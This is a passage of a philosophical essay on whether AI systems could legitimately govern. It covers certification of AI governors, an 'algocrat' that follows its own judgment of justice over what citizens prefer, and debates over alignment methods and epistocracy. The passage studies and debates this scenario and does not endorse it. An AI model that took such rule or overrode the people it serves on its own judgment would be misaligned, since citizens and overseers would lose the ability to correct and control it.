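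This certificate comes closest to neutrality, because Vera and Tomas would both want a governor that was good at carrying out their own aims. If one system did better than its rivals with every set of aims, everyone could rank it first. Otherwise, the testers would again have to decide how much weight to give each set of aims. Suppose system X scores 90 with Vera's aims and 60 with Tomas's, while system Y scores 75 with both. Both systems average 75. Y ranks first if the testers compare each system's worst result. X ranks first, by 78 to 75, if they weight the scores by how often they expect each side to win elections and expect Vera's side to win 60 per cent of them.

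People would also disagree about whether a governor should serve every aim. If a majority votes for detention without trial, Vera may want a governor that carries it out, and Tomas will want one that refuses. If the certificate rewarded obedience to any aim, the refusal would count as a failure. The testers could list the aims a governor should reject, but Vera and Tomas would disagree about which aims belong on the list.

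### Do the objections to rule by the wise apply to AI?

Many people say they would accept AI rulers in some form. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and above 75 per cent in China.

Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that follows its own judgment about justice and the common good instead of doing whatever citizens prefer. It would be harder to reject on grounds of equality than a human elite. Giving graduates extra votes implies that some citizens are wiser or worthier than others. An algocrat would rule over all citizens alike, and would not live among them or enjoy privileges at their expense. Lechterman adds that people who value democracy only for its results would have to prefer the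 algocrat if it reliably produced better ones.

Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, don't apply to rule by an AI system that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively.

That definition assumes what a certified record would have to prove. A record could show that an AI system forecasts unemployment better than any human, but not that the system is right about how large a fall in burglary would justify detention without trial. Mill's critics suspected that educated voters might share a hidden bias, and citizens could suspect an AI system of having one too, especially if it ranked values differently than they did.

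The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current ways of giving AI systems values don't solve this problem. They examined three methods: collecting moral judgments from large numbers of people, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written list of principles. They concluded that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a system's answers to controversial moral questions, because none shows that the answers are correct or gives the system political authority.

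Donahue and his opponents are partly answering different questions. Donahue asks what would be wrong with AI rule if the AI system really made better decisions, while Schuster and Kilov ask why people who can't confirm this should accept what it decides. An AI governor that made better decisions might avoid the usual objections and still face a reasonable one from citizens, who would be unable to confirm that its decisions were better.

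In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that Schuster and Kilov have misunderstood the three methods. Developers use the methods to put values into an AI system, but the methods don't determine which values to put in. Experts could write the list of principles, for example, or everyone affected could vote on it. This seems correct, so the failings of current methods don't rule out a democratic way of choosing an AI governor's values.

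Steingrüber and Baum also explain why a vote might help. If people knew for certain which principles were right, they could justify imposing them on that basis. Since reasonable people disagree, they may need a political justification instead, such as giving everyone affected a say. But Steingrüber and Baum doubt that votes or experts alone would be enough, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

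Donahue rejects AI rule on other grounds. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country bans child labour after decades of campaigning and argument. Its citizens have achieved something together that they would not have achieved if an AI governor had imposed the same ban. This objection applies even to a governor that never makes a mistake, so no certificate could answer it.

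Citizens may disagree about how much such achievements matter. The children would probably have preferred the ban that came in an afternoon. Lechterman discusses the related worry that people would feel alienated from a society whose laws did not come from them, but thinks many might accept this in return for much less injustice. The objection is also weaker against an AI governor that carries out aims its citizens have argued over and chosen, because the moral decisions would still be partly theirs.
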